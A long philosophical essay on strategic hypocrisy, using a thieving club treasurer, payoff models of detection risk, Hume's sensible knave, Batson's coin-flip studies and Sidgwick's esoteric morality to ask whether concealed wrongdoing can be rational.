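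Jordan and colleagues' honest hypocrites suggest a reasonable compromise. Nearly all of Demski's examples are people who admit that they fall short, or would if asked, and most people already seem willing to forgive them. Forgiving them doesn't help a strategic hypocrite, who has to keep her breaches secret. The members could therefore be gentle with a treasurer who says she is bad at keeping receipts and wants to improve, while treating a concealed theft as seriously as before. But they would need to watch for a treasurer who admits to bad record-keeping so that missing money won't surprise anyone.

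### Trusting people who are known to be clever

Richard Ngo, who has written about AI and ethics, argues that the most useful moral attitude towards others depends on how capable they are compared with us. Caring about their welfare is most useful when they are much less capable, as infants and animals are. Honesty and fairness suit dealings between rough equals. Deference makes sense towards people who are much more capable, but only if they are trustworthy, which is hard to tell because they are probably also better at deception. Ngo adds that cult leaders exploit this.

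The job example shows how this can hurt an honest person. Suppose again that a liar who is exposed loses 10 points, but that the employer now knows which applicants are skilled concealers. If an ordinary applicant says that she is a vegan, he can believe her, because an ordinary omnivore would not dare to lie. If a skilled applicant says it, he learns nothing, because she would say it whether or not it was true. If only half of the skilled applicants are sincere, he turns them all away, because he needs at least 60%. A sincere vegan with a reputation for cleverness therefore loses a job that a less clever sincere vegan would get.

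People do not seem to be this wary by default. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2021), in *Calculating Hypocrites Effect*, asked 162 people to imagine being human resources managers assessing an intern who had given nothing on a charity website. Those who thought the intern more competent also thought him more moral. But someone can be capable at work without being good at deceiving people, and participants who liked the intern may have rated him highly on everything.

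Competence did count against the intern if he was a hypocrite. Some readers also learned that he had condemned others for not donating. This lowered his moral rating by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale among readers who thought him highly competent, and by about 0.4 among the rest. Dong and colleagues explain that people assume a competent person could have lived up to his words, so they see the failure as deliberate and selfish.

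The other three studies by Dong and colleagues provide weaker evidence. One, about market researchers who faked data, did not find a statistically significant effect. Another found a significant effect for people with a senior job in an unrelated organisation, but not for those whose senior job was in the organisation whose values they had betrayed. When Dong and colleagues pooled all four studies, the correlation between hypocrisy and moral judgement was −0.24 for competent people and −0.11 for less competent ones.

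If people do punish clever hypocrites more harshly, the harsher punishment partly makes up for the lower chance of catching them. To be deterred, a skilled concealer with a 5% chance of being caught would need to face more than twice the penalty that deters someone with a 10% chance. We can't tell from questionnaire ratings whether punishments differ that much in practice. Harsher punishment for clever hypocrites also wouldn't deter a skilled concealer whom everyone thinks is foolish, which gives her another reason to hide her ability.

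An honest person who cannot hide her cleverness can instead make herself easier to catch. Suppose the skilled applicant offers to accept a check that would raise her chance of being caught in a lie from 5% to 15%. The expected penalty for lying becomes 1.5 points, more than the job is worth, so only a sincere vegan would make the offer and the employer can believe her. This works only if her talents do not help her pass the check. Ngo's advice for dealing with capable people one does not fully trust includes relying on several different points of view and some firm principles. A club whose treasurer is a brilliant accountant could have an outsider check the books each year, and an honest treasurer would have good reason to suggest this herself.

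## What a hypocrite loses without being caught

In the calculations so far, the treasurer loses nothing from an undiscovered theft. On that assumption, premise 3, that some breaches gain more than they risk, is easy to satisfy, because she can reduce the risk by hiding her thefts better. But some philosophers have thought that even a secret theft harms the thief, and hiding it better would not reduce that harm.

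Suppose each theft takes m points from her in this way. The break-even detection probability in the earlier model becomes

p* = (g − m)(1 − d) / (dT).

With the same numbers as before, a loss of 1.1 points per theft lowers the break-even detection probability from 1.6% to 1%. A treasurer who faces a 1% detection probability and steals at every opportunity then does no better than an honest one, instead of coming out 18 points ahead. If the loss per theft, m, is more than the 3 points she gains, she should be honest even if she could never be caught.

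Stealing rarely would spare a hypocrite most of the guilt that follows theft, but it wouldn't reduce the loneliness of always pretending. If she steals only the 12-point sums, about once in ten periods, she can lose about 10 points of contentment per theft and still do as well as an honest person. But if pretending makes her lose contentment in every period, a loss of about 1 point each time is enough to cancel her advantage.

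### Plato's reply

In Book 4 of the *Republic*, Socrates answers Glaucon by dividing the soul into three parts: reason, appetite, and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. In a just soul, reason rules with the help of spirit and appetite accepts this, while in an unjust soul the parts fight for control. Socrates compares justice to health, and Glaucon agrees that if life is not worth living with a ruined body, it can hardly be so with a ruined soul, however rich and powerful one is. In Book 9, Socrates adds that a wrongdoer who escapes notice is worse off than one who is punished, because punishment might have tamed his appetites. If he is right, the treasurer is worse off for being good at hiding what she does.

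Glaucon asked about theft and murder, but Socrates replied with a theory about the order of the soul. The philosopher David Sachs argued in 1963 that Plato needs to connect the two, in particular by showing that someone with a well-ordered soul would not commit ordinary crimes. Socrates claims that such a person would be the last to embezzle a deposit of gold, but he hardly argues for it. The treasurer looks like a counterexample. She plans years ahead and resists most temptations, so her reason seems to control her appetites well.

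Plato could reply that her reason only serves her appetite, since she uses it to work out how to get money and never to consider whether money is worth wanting. He describes someone like her in Book 8, a man who loves money above everything. He is honest in business, where he has a reputation to protect, but cheats when it is safe, for instance as the guardian of an orphan. He holds down his worse desires out of fear, so he is divided against himself, though his better desires usually win. When Glaucon ranks five types of men by happiness, this man comes third, well above the tyrant, whose misery is Plato's most vivid evidence that injustice is bad for the unjust. So even on Plato's account, a careful cheat has a worse life than a just person but may be far from wretched.

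### Hume's reply

Hume answers the knave by appealing to feelings that most of his readers would recognise, and he needs no theory of the soul to do so. He observes that honest people dislike treachery too much for any profit to tempt them. He then says that happiness requires peace of mind, a sense of one's own integrity, and satisfaction when looking back on one's conduct. He also warns that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to overreach.

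Finally, Hume supposes that the knaves are never found out. He thinks they are still "the greatest dupes", because they have given up a good character, at least in their own eyes, for "worthless toys and gewgaws". In his view, the best pleasures are free, including conversation, company, study, health, the beauties of nature and, above all, peaceful reflection on one's own conduct. He thinks a person needs very little money beyond the cost of necessities, and that the luxuries more money buys are feverish and empty.

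Overreaching matters only because it leads to discovery, so that part of the reply adds nothing against a careful knave. The argument about free pleasures applies to him, but it is weaker than it sounds. The treasurer can steal forty pounds and still enjoy a walk or a good book. She clearly loses only one of the pleasures Hume lists, that of reviewing her own conduct, and she may never have cared for it. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) interprets Hume as comparing the total pleasure in two whole lives, so that a knave may be fairly happy and still have made the worse choice. The paper concludes that the argument fails, and that Hume knew this but offered it because it is generally true and benefits society.

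Hume concedes that he can say little to satisfy a knave whose heart does not rebel at the thought of villainy, and who has therefore lost "a considerable motive to virtue". Pigden explains this concession by Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that a belief can move a person to act only with the help of some desire or feeling. A knave might know as much about right and wrong as an anthropologist from another planet could learn and still not care, in which case he has made no mistake that an argument could correct.

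Pigden also thinks the first part of Hume's reply is nearly a tautology. Hume limits it to "ingenuous natures", so it comes close to the claim that people who care more about doing right than about money care more about doing right than about money. The second part has a similar limit, since Hume expects every honest man "who feels the importance" of integrity to cherish it. Browne argues that neither guilt nor prudence can support the inflexible honesty Hume wants. For example, someone who feels only mild guilt may just hold out for a larger sum.

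Several of Hume's early critics thought that only religion could give a knave a reason to be honest when no one would catch him. George Gleig, writing in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1797, imagined a knave who secretly robs a worthless miser, makes himself comfortable for life, and gives some of the money to the poor. Gleig saw nothing in Hume's theory to stop him. Someone who believes that God sees and punishes every theft would always put the detection probability at 1. Pigden objects that these critics assumed knavery must be irrational, which is what they needed to prove.

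### Gauthier and Baier on the knave's interests

Gauthier's *Artificial Virtues and the Sensible Knave* starts from a puzzle in Hume's account of promises. Hume holds that an act can be a duty only if people have some motive for it besides the sense of duty, and that they have no such motive for keeping promises, so a promise seems to create only a pretended obligation. Gauthier answers that Hume also recognises a real obligation, based on interest, because everyone benefits from the practice of keeping promises. But the knave makes exceptions precisely where justice doesn't serve his interest. According to *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave*, Gauthier calls it an "error" to think that we are morally obliged to be just in those cases. On this view, the knave is right by Hume's own standard, though honest people don't realise it.

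Annette Baier, another Hume scholar, replied that there is no neutral way to compare the knave's idea of self-interest with an honest person's. What is in someone's interest depends on what that person values. If the treasurer would despise herself for stealing the forty pounds, she is better off without them, and leaving the money alone is not a mistake. Baier thinks Hume said exactly what he should have said to people like her.

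Both can be right, because the honest person and the knave may each have no reason to envy the other. The harder case is someone who could still become either. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* points out that the pain of a guilty conscience gives a reason to avoid guilt only to people who already have a conscience, and doesn't settle whether it is good to have one. A treasurer who feels bad about stealing could stop stealing or try to stop feeling bad about it.

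Hume comes closest to helping the hypocrite just before he introduces the knave, when he imagines a man who can freely choose his own desires. Any passion gives pleasure when satisfied, but kindness is also pleasant to feel and to remember. It earns other people's goodwill too, whereas greed and ambition make them jealous. Hume thinks that people mostly know this already. Those who lack kindness do so because they cannot feel it at will, not because they would dislike being kind.

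This is a good argument for choosing to be kind if one can, but a weaker argument for honesty. Gleig's knave is generous to the poor, and a treasurer might be devoted to her friends while stealing from an insurance company.

Baldwin (2004), in *Hume's knave and the interests of justice*, defends Hume against Gauthier's criticism and argues that the knave does not undermine the view that justice rests on interest. But according to *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave*, Baldwin concedes that the motives he describes are reasons to prefer justice to public injustice. They therefore give a thief who is sure of secrecy no reason to be just beyond those Hume gave.

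### Mr Elliot

Pigden thinks that Jane Austen's *Persuasion* contains an almost perfect portrait of the sensible knave. When William Elliot is poor, he lives off his rich friends, the Smiths, and encourages the extravagance that ruins them. After Mr Smith dies, William doesn't bother to help the widow, now poor and ill, recover some property in the West Indies. He marries for money and neglects his wife. Later, as a widower, he courts his cousin Anne Elliot while secretly pursuing Mrs Clay. He wants to stop Mrs Clay from marrying Anne's father and having a son, who would inherit the title William expects.

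Mr Elliot's hypocrisy almost entirely succeeds. Mrs Smith eventually tells Anne what he is like, which ends any chance of his marrying her, but few other people find out. He leaves Bath with Mrs Clay as his mistress, still rich and still heir to a baronetcy. Pigden admits that we might not want Mr Elliot's "impoverished emotional life", but adds that Mr Elliot might not want an emotional life with scruples like ours.

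A novelist can reward whomever she likes, so Mr Elliot's success isn't evidence about how often knaves prosper. He is still a useful example because his good fortune seems believable, and it is hard to name anything he wanted and lost through wickedness, apart from Anne. He loses her partly through bad luck, since he did not expect his old friend's widow to turn up in Bath. But a pretence can keep people at a distance even when nobody sees through it. Anne distrusts him before she hears anything against him, because he is polished and agreeable with everybody and never says the wrong thing, and she feels that she cannot rely on the sincerity of someone so controlled.

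### Friends who know only the pretence

Aristotle thought that someone who wins a friend by faking a good character wrongs that friend more seriously than a counterfeiter wrongs his victims, because friendship is worth more than money. The pretender also loses something, because her friend's affection is for a character she doesn't have. A treasurer who falsifies her accounts can't enjoy a friend's praise for her honesty as an honest woman would, and she knows the friendship might end if her friend learned the truth.

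How much she loses depends on how much of herself she fakes. Her friends may love her for her jokes and her patience with their children, which are real. Most people hide something from their friends without finding every friendship hollow, and hiding a few stolen match fees may harm her friendships no more than hiding a debt would. Mr Elliot loses more, because nearly everything people like about him is an act.

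The philosopher Gerald Postema draws a stronger conclusion from Hume. He thinks people need to show themselves honestly to others, who can then confirm that they are who they think they are. Postema argues that a knave, who can never do this, has no stable sense of who he is. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* rejects this, both as a reading of Hume and because successful hypocrites do not lose their sense of who they are. This objection seems correct, though a hypocrite can know who she is and still be lonely.

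A hypocrite also loses good advice. Somebody on the committee will probably tell an honest treasurer if she trusts builders too much, but nobody can warn a dishonest one that she is getting careless about which receipts she destroys, because nobody knows she destroys any. Her friends will also base their advice about jobs and marriages on a character she doesn't have. This affects premise 6, that an able agent can know she is able, because other people's corrections are one of the main ways anyone learns the limits of her judgement.

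She could tell one friend the truth. Suppose that in each period this friend has a 1% chance of letting the secret slip, on top of the existing 1% chance of discovery. Stealing at every opportunity would then be worth about 189 points to her, less than the 200 for honesty. To make up for the extra risk, having someone who really knew her would have to be worth about 2 points per period, two-thirds of what she steals. The secret clubs that Adeimantus imagined would offer company and expert advice, but every member would be a proven cheat who could also let her secret slip.

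Whether a purely selfish person needs to care about any of this depends on what she wants for herself. Under Premise 1, she should maximise her own payoff, which can include being loved for what she is just as it can include money. Hume makes a similar point when he denies that selfishness and kindness are opposites. He argues that self-love needs some other desire to give it an object, and that a miser who lends out his income has really spent it on satisfying his avarice. So a selfish woman who wants close friends has a selfish reason not to live by pretence.

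But someone may want only company, favours and the occasional loan from her friends, and she can get all of these by imitating friendship well. She misses nothing if her friends don't know what she is really like, although she still needs the advice.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

A hypocrite could escape some of these losses by believing in her own honesty. She would have peace of mind and could enjoy her friends' praise. She would also be harder to catch, if Robert Trivers is right about self-deception. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he reasoned that if animals often deceive each other, natural selection will favour those that can spot deception. It should then also favour some self-deception, because an animal unaware of its own motives will not give them away by subtle signs. In a 2011 article, he and the psychologist William von Hippel added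 that a self-deceiver avoids the mental effort of keeping two versions of events in mind, and that people punish her less if they find out, since she did not mean to mislead them.

*Hypocrisy and self-deception* (1997) reaches a similar view without appealing to biology. It argues that consciously deceiving everyone all the time defeats the hypocrite's purposes, so she would do best to believe the deception herself. Fully conscious hypocrites should therefore be rare, and we should be slower to accuse people of hypocrisy and less harsh when we do.

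Self-deception may help the treasurer less than Trivers's theory suggests. Strangers detect lies at little better than chance, so she has few signs to suppress when she talks to them. Most people who discover a lie do so later, from evidence or from someone else. Believing in her accounts would not make the figures add up. Self-deception would help her most with people who know her well and talk to her often, as Anne talks to Mr Elliot.

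### Batson's coin

The best-known evidence that people fool themselves in this way comes from Batson's coin-flip experiments. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three studies with a total of 80 female students. Each student assigned one task to herself and the other to a second participant, who would never meet her or know that anyone had made the choice. One task was dull, and the other earned raffle tickets for a $30 prize. In the first study, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 students took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

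In the second study, the students read that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, and they received a coin they could flip in private. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. Fair flips would produce a result that lopsided in their favour only about 1% of the time, so several of them probably ignored the result or flipped again.

The flippers also rated their choice as more moral. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who took the better task after flipping gave themselves an average of 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping (Sie, 2015, *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*). Some flippers had won fairly, which might have explained the difference, but Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this explanation in *Moral hypocrisy* and found no support for it. When they secretly watched the flips, those who had cheated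 still rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who had not flipped the coin.

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) consider whether people manage this by misperceiving what they did or by avoiding any comparison with their standards. Labelling the sides of the coin, so that nobody could be confused about who had won, did not reduce the cheating. But when participants chose in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves, the coin's results became fair. This suggests that the cheats had known how the coin landed but had not thought about what it meant. When the researchers did not stress fairness beforehand, the bias partly returned even with the mirror, and some participants decided that taking the better task was the right thing to do.

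Sie doubts that the students did anything wrong by taking the better task. If you notice a bracelet on the ground while helping a stranger pick up spilled shopping, you need not toss a coin for it with a person who arrives a moment later. The student who gets to choose may likewise just be lucky, and perhaps felt obliged to share her luck only because the experimenters brought up fairness. This defence is reasonable for students who took the task openly, but weaker for those who flipped the coin and then ignored the result, since they had chosen the procedure themselves.

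Batson's groups were tiny, but larger studies have found a weaker form of his main result. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, asked people online to divide two arithmetic tasks, one taking five minutes and the other twenty, using a coin of their own if they liked. In the two studies with real coins, 343 people said they would flip, and 237 of them (69%) reported winning the shorter task. If about half really won, then about 38% of the losers lied. The same calculation gives 80% for Batson's experiment. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* records a failed replication of a related, well-known study by Valdesolo and DeSteno, in which people had judged wrongdoing more leniently when a member of their own group committed it.

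It is less certain that the cheats deceive themselves than that they cheat. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, found that people were willing to let a coin decide how to divide money only if they could fudge the result. They must in some sense have seen the chance to cheat before they agreed to be fair, and the researchers conclude that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. The high ratings in Batson's studies might then have been lies told to the experimenter. But this makes the mirror's effect hard to explain, because someone who was knowingly cheating would have learned nothing from seeing her own face. Some people in these experiments were probably strategic hypocrites, while others had managed not to think about what they were doing.

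### More convincing but less accurate

The argument for hypocrisy assumes an agent who judges her chances accurately (premise 4) and hides what she is doing (premise 5). If Trivers is right, she could hide it better by deceiving herself about it, but then she would also judge her chances less accurately.

*Why we cheat* (Rothgerber, 2023) describes an experiment by Zoe Chance and colleagues in which some people took a maths quiz with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. They scored well, and then greatly overestimated how they would do on a test without the answers. This kind of mistake would ruin a knave, who would credit her own skill for success that came from an easy opportunity. The result needs independent confirmation, because journals have since retracted other papers by two of the study's co-authors over doubts about the data.

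The earlier model of estimates shows how the two effects might balance. A treasurer whose possible breaches averaged −5 points gained 13 points from 100 opportunities, provided that she allowed for her errors. If self-deception made her convincing enough to raise the average to −4, and her judgement stayed as good as before, she would gain 23 points. If self-deception also added 3 points of wishful thinking to every estimate, she would gain only 14, which is 1 more than she gained by lying knowingly, and if it added 5 points to every estimate, she would lose 5 points overall.

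She would do best to deceive herself only about matters that don't affect her estimates. For example, she might persuade herself that the club owes her the forty pounds for years of unpaid work. This would ease her conscience and still let her judge the risks coldly. But she would know that the members disagree and that she is hiding the money from them, so she could still give herself away. To look completely innocent, she would have to believe that she had taken nothing.

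Batson's students could be vague about what they had done because they made one choice in private and nobody was going to ask about it later. The treasurer has to remember which entries in the books are false and what she told the visiting captain, and she can hardly do that while believing every entry is true.

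## Publicity: policies that cannot be openly avowed

The treasurer can tell the club's members that she hates theft, or even that she is bad at keeping receipts. She can't tell them that she takes their money whenever she is sure nobody will find out, because they would take away the cash box. Many philosophers think something must be wrong with a policy that works only while other people don't know about it, but they disagree about whether it is irrational, unjust, or merely unsuitable as a morality for everyone.

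### Kant, Rawls and advice to others

Publicity is the requirement that everyone could know and openly state a principle without defeating its purpose. Immanuel Kant came close to this idea in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), with his example of a lying promise. A man needs money and can borrow it only by promising to pay it back, which he knows he will never do. Kant asks him to state his maxim, the rule he is acting on, and to imagine everyone in need of money acting on it. Nobody would then believe such promises, so he could not borrow by making one.

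The treasurer's maxim is to take the club's money whenever she is sure that nobody will find out. If every treasurer acted on it, members would soon stop handing over cash, so the maxim fails Kant's test. She might try a narrower one, such as stealing only while most other treasurers are honest. If everyone followed that maxim, some treasurers would stop stealing as honest ones became scarce, and trust might partly survive. Kant's followers still argue about how to describe maxims so that people can't pass the test by adding convenient details.

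Kant's publicity principle, from *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), fits the treasurer's case better. Under it, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. Kant reasons that if I cannot admit my plan without making everyone resist it, the plan must threaten them all with injustice. The treasurer fails this test too. The members would resist her plan because the money is theirs.

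The principle applies to the maxim, not to every detail of an action. A club could decide at its annual meeting to count the cash on an unannounced day. The date has to stay secret, but the members can discuss the policy openly, and an honest treasurer could vote for it.

Kant thought an action could pass the test and still be unjust, because someone much more powerful than everyone else has no need to hide his intentions. The Foole's heir could announce his principles to the whole court once he is safely on the throne. Some people also fail the test for good reasons. Kant accepted that it rules out rebellion even against a tyrant, since rebels cannot announce their plans. People who hide refugees from a murderous government can't tell that government what they are doing either, though they could defend it to almost anyone else. The treasurer has no such defence, because she has to deceive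 the people she is robbing.

John Rawls asks in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. He requires that everyone know the chosen principles and know that everyone else has accepted them. Hooker (2010) explains in *Publicity in morality* that this requirement means moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding behaviour and for justifying one's actions to others.

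Rawls considers a free rider's principle, which requires everyone to act justly except one person, who may do as he likes. He excludes it because principles of justice may not single out a particular person. The treasurer could get around this by proposing that anyone who can hide a theft may steal. But people who did not know their own position would realise they were more likely to be victims than successful thieves, so they would reject this principle as well.

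Some trust might survive if her policy were generally known. If a treasurer saved the members five hundred pounds' worth of work a year, they might keep her even if they knew she was taking forty. But once they knew how she thought, they would check wherever she felt safe stealing, and stealing might no longer be worth the risk. She could instead ask for forty pounds a year as a fee, but she keeps quiet because she expects the members to refuse. If they agreed, she would pass the test and would no longer be stealing.

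The third test is whether she could advise other people to follow her policy. She could safely advise a niece who keeps the accounts of a choir in another town, as long as the niece doesn't repeat the advice, but not the rest of her own committee, who would either check the books or take the money before she did. Advising the public would be even worse, so she passes the test only with a few carefully chosen listeners.

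### Whether an egoist can preach egoism

Some philosophers have thought that failing the third test shows a contradiction in selfishness itself. In 1957 the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin made this argument against ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for himself.

Hauptli's (2013) *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* identifies Medlin's target as the person who says that everyone ought to pursue his own interests simply because that is what people ought to do. It distinguishes this egoist from two other people. Someone who intends to look after himself, and thinks everyone else should look after him too, merely has contempt for morality. Someone who recommends selfishness because it will make everybody happier is really a utilitarian with mistaken beliefs about economics or human nature.

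When this egoist tries to win converts, he seems to act against his own principle, because people he persuades to be selfish will pursue their interests at his expense. He might reply that he enjoys preaching more than he suffers from the results, or that people who understood their interests properly would leave him alone. Medlin finds both replies weak, because they justify teaching the doctrine only in special circumstances.

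Medlin's main argument depends on his view that ultimate moral principles are neither true nor false, and that people assert them to express their own attitudes and influence those of others. An egoist who asserts egoism to Tom, Dick and Harry therefore expresses both a wish that Tom come out on top and indifference to Tom, and the same two attitudes toward Dick, Harry and himself. He can't sincerely want all of this, and his listeners can't use it to decide what to do.

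The philosopher John Hospers replied that the egoist could have the more modest hope that each of them tries to come out on top, as a neutral spectator hopes for a hard-fought match. This removes the inconsistency, but it suits an egoist who enjoys danger much better than one who wants an easy life. The treasurer, for example, doesn't hope that the builder will try hard to cheat her.

Jesse Kalin gave a reply that fits her better. A chess player can see that his opponent ought to move her bishop and put his king in check. He need not want her to make the move, and he does best to keep quiet and hope she misses it. Likewise, an egoist can believe that everyone ought to be selfish without wanting them to be or saying so. *Weak Universal Egoism as a Non-ethical System* (Carlson, 1978) summarises Kalin's later version as holding that to say someone ought to act selfishly means only that he has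 conclusive reasons to do so, not that his doing so would be good or desirable.

I think Kalin's reply succeeds against the charge of inconsistency, but it changes the subject slightly. Tilley (2023) points out in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism* that Kalin defines egoism by what a person ought to do all things considered, whereas most people define it by what a person morally ought to do. A view that its believers have to hide from each other makes an odd morality, since they could not use it to settle a dispute or bring up a child. But the treasurer needs only a view about what is rational for her, and she can hold that view without telling anyone.

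Tilley reports a long-standing consensus that attempts to prove egoism inconsistent have failed, and he answers the one he finds most challenging. Richmond Campbell argued in 1972 that egoism can require one person to do something and another to prevent it, although they cannot both succeed. For example, the treasurer ought to take the forty pounds, and a rival who wants her job ought to stop her. In Tilley's counterexample, Mel's mother will give two million dollars to charity if he climbs a mountain, but his father will give thirty million if Nell stops him by taking his equipment. Mel knows that Nell will not try to stop him. On almost any moral theory, he ought to climb and she ought to prevent it. Campbell's argument would therefore refute utilitarianism along with egoism, which makes it hard to believe.

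### Self-effacing and self-defeating theories

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished self-effacing theories from self-defeating ones, which helps explain what goes wrong when people cannot openly hold a view. A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people ought to make themselves believe some other theory. A theory is self-defeating if following it makes people worse at achieving the aims it gives them.

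Selfishness might be self-effacing for someone who cannot hide it, since she may have a selfish reason to start caring about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) doubts that she would usually have to change what she cares about, because other people will believe that they matter to her if she acts that way for long enough. Changing could also turn out badly for her, since her new morality might one day require a sacrifice for which nobody could compensate her. A gifted deceiver can keep her selfish beliefs and conceal them, so her selfishness would be secret but not self-effacing.

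Parfit argues that a self-effacing theory may still be true. He imagines that Satan rules the universe and makes belief in the true moral theory have bad effects. People would then have good reason to believe something false, but this would not change which theory is true. This seems right, though it does little to help anyone who wants a theory to live by.

Selfishness is also what Parfit calls collectively self-defeating, because when Ann and Ben both break the rule, they each do worse than if both had kept it. He thinks this is a serious fault in a morality, because a morality is supposed to tell a whole group how to live together. It is not the same fault in a theory of what is rational for one person, because Ann gets more points by breaking the rule than by keeping it.

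This distinction settles most of the dispute about the treasurer. Her policy would defeat itself if everyone followed it or if the members knew about it, so it cannot be a morality that they share. But premise 1 requires only that she do what is best for herself in the world as it is. Her policy is not irrational just because it would fail in those other conditions, in the same way that a plan to rob a bank is not a bad one just because it would fail if the robber published it.

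Kant would not accept this, because he thinks reason forbids acting on a maxim that not everyone could act on. Yet the wrongdoers he describes sound clear-headed. He says that when we break a duty, we still want the rule to stand, with an exception for ourselves. Hume's knave wants the same thing. To call the knave irrational, a Kantian has to reject premise 1, and pointing out that he wants an exception is not enough to do that. Rawls, more cautiously, thought egoism was consistent, and in that sense not irrational, but considered it a challenge to morality rather than a moral view.

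The treasurer does lose an honest defence by failing the tests. If the members catch her, she can't justify herself with any principle that she believes and they would accept. She can only apologise insincerely for breaking the rule they thought she accepted.

### Sidgwick's enlightened few

People who care about everyone's good can also end up with policies they cannot avow. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick faced this problem in *The Methods of Ethics*, in a passage reprinted in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. He thought following rules such as telling the truth and keeping promises generally makes people happier, but that breaking them would sometimes do more good.

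Some of these exceptions would be for people with "exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". A community of enlightened utilitarians could openly accept them, but announcing them in the utilitarian's own community might weaken the ordinary rules and do more harm than good. He therefore has to consider how public to make his advice and example, because that determines who will hear the advice or copy the example.

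Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do and privately recommend something that it would be wrong to advocate openly, or to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. Some acts may be right only if the person can keep them fairly secret. If he can count on complete secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend in private. Sidgwick admits that ordinary people reject such ideas, and he thinks there are good utilitarian reasons for them to keep doing so. He writes that the view that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret", although he published it in a book.

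Philosophers call this esoteric morality, which includes the views that some acts are right only if they stay secret and that some people should not believe the true moral theory. Michael Cholbi distinguishes it from theories like Hare's, in which most of us should follow simple rules because we are not ideal reasoners, whom Hare calls archangels. Everyone may know why Hare recommends the rules, whereas an esoteric moralist would prefer that some people never learn the reasons.

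In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010; Polish version *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013), De Lazari-Radek and Singer give the best recent defence of Sidgwick. They are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and they give an example for each of his claims. Suppose people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but would give up on ethics if they heard this. A campaign that asked for 10% of their income might raise much more. A consequentialist should then publicly recommend 10%, give more herself, and privately tell the few people who could meet the higher standard to do the same.

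The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer has done this. *Singer and the Noble Lie* argues that a true utilitarian has to hide what utilitarianism requires, because the truth drives listeners away. Singer has since agreed that promoting the 10% figure would be esoteric morality if it raised the most money. But he would tell anyone who questioned the figure that giving more would be better, so the policy is only partly secret. Unlike the treasurer, who professes a stricter standard than she follows, a consequentialist who recommends 10% and gives 30% professes a laxer one.

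In another of their examples, a soldier faces life in prison for desertion and begs the general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trustworthy people know he deserted, so the general gives him duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. The army would be weaker if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, but if nobody learns of it, the children keep their father and the army loses nothing.

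Their hardest case is a surgeon who could let a patient die during a difficult brain operation, without anyone suspecting, and use his organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing the patient would be right if the surgeon could be certain of perfect secrecy and would never be tempted to do it again in a riskier case. They add that no real surgeon has such certainty, and that we should tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it. Most readers will think the killing is wrong however well the surgeon hides it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer welcome this reaction because it protects patients, but that answer would explain away any objection equally well.

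### Government House

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind a small group of officials who govern a population and alone understand the real purpose of its rules. They teach people simple rules for their own good, and quietly break those rules when they judge it best.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede much of this as a description of colonial government. Officials who debate policy only with one another, and never with the people they rule, tend to convince themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. Elites have usually found it easy to justify their privileges to themselves. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer do not think that secrecy always involves a ruling class, since the general who spares a deserter is not claiming to belong to a superior people.

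Rawls and Bernard Gert hold that morality must be a public system that everyone understands. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that this view settles a real question by definition. Someone who could do the most good in secret wants to know whether she should, and telling her that the word "morality" applies only to public rules does not answer her question.

They do accept a weaker requirement, that anyone who secretly breaks a rule must be willing for others to do the same in relevantly similar circumstances, including the secrecy. They think this separates moral judgements from selfish ones. The general can probably meet the requirement, since he could accept that other generals should spare other deserters when nobody will find out. The treasurer fails it because she would be furious to learn that her solicitor was robbing her, however well he hid it.

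Even so, de Lazari-Radek and Singer want ethics to be open in most cases. Societies work better when people share a code and can trust each other to follow it. When policies are open, the people they affect can criticize them. Children learn morality in public, from teachers who must know the rules themselves. And many people would prefer not to be deceived even if they never found out, which matters to utilitarians who value satisfied preferences as well as pleasant experiences. These are strong reasons, but a person considering a secret breach has to judge how strong they are in her case.

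### Objections from Hooker and Cholbi

Brad Hooker defends rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows the code whose general acceptance would have the best results. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, he says that Sidgwick's kind of "paternalistic duplicity" would be wrong even if it did the most good. He imagines a genius living among a million people who can understand only very simple rules. The genius could do more good by following more complicated rules. Hooker thinks he should still follow the simple ones, unless following them would lead to disaster, because morality is a shared code.

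De Lazari-Radek and Singer use Hooker's exception for disasters against him. Suppose the million are soldiers who must learn to stay at their posts until someone orders them to retreat. If they may use their own judgement, they will run at the first sign of danger and lose the war. The genius correctly sees that his platoon's position is hopeless, and escapes. A television crew then asks why he left. If he says that he was allowed to avoid a disaster, soldiers everywhere will start making the same excuse, which would be disastrous. So he has to lie, and Hooker's rule makes the lie right because it prevents that disaster.

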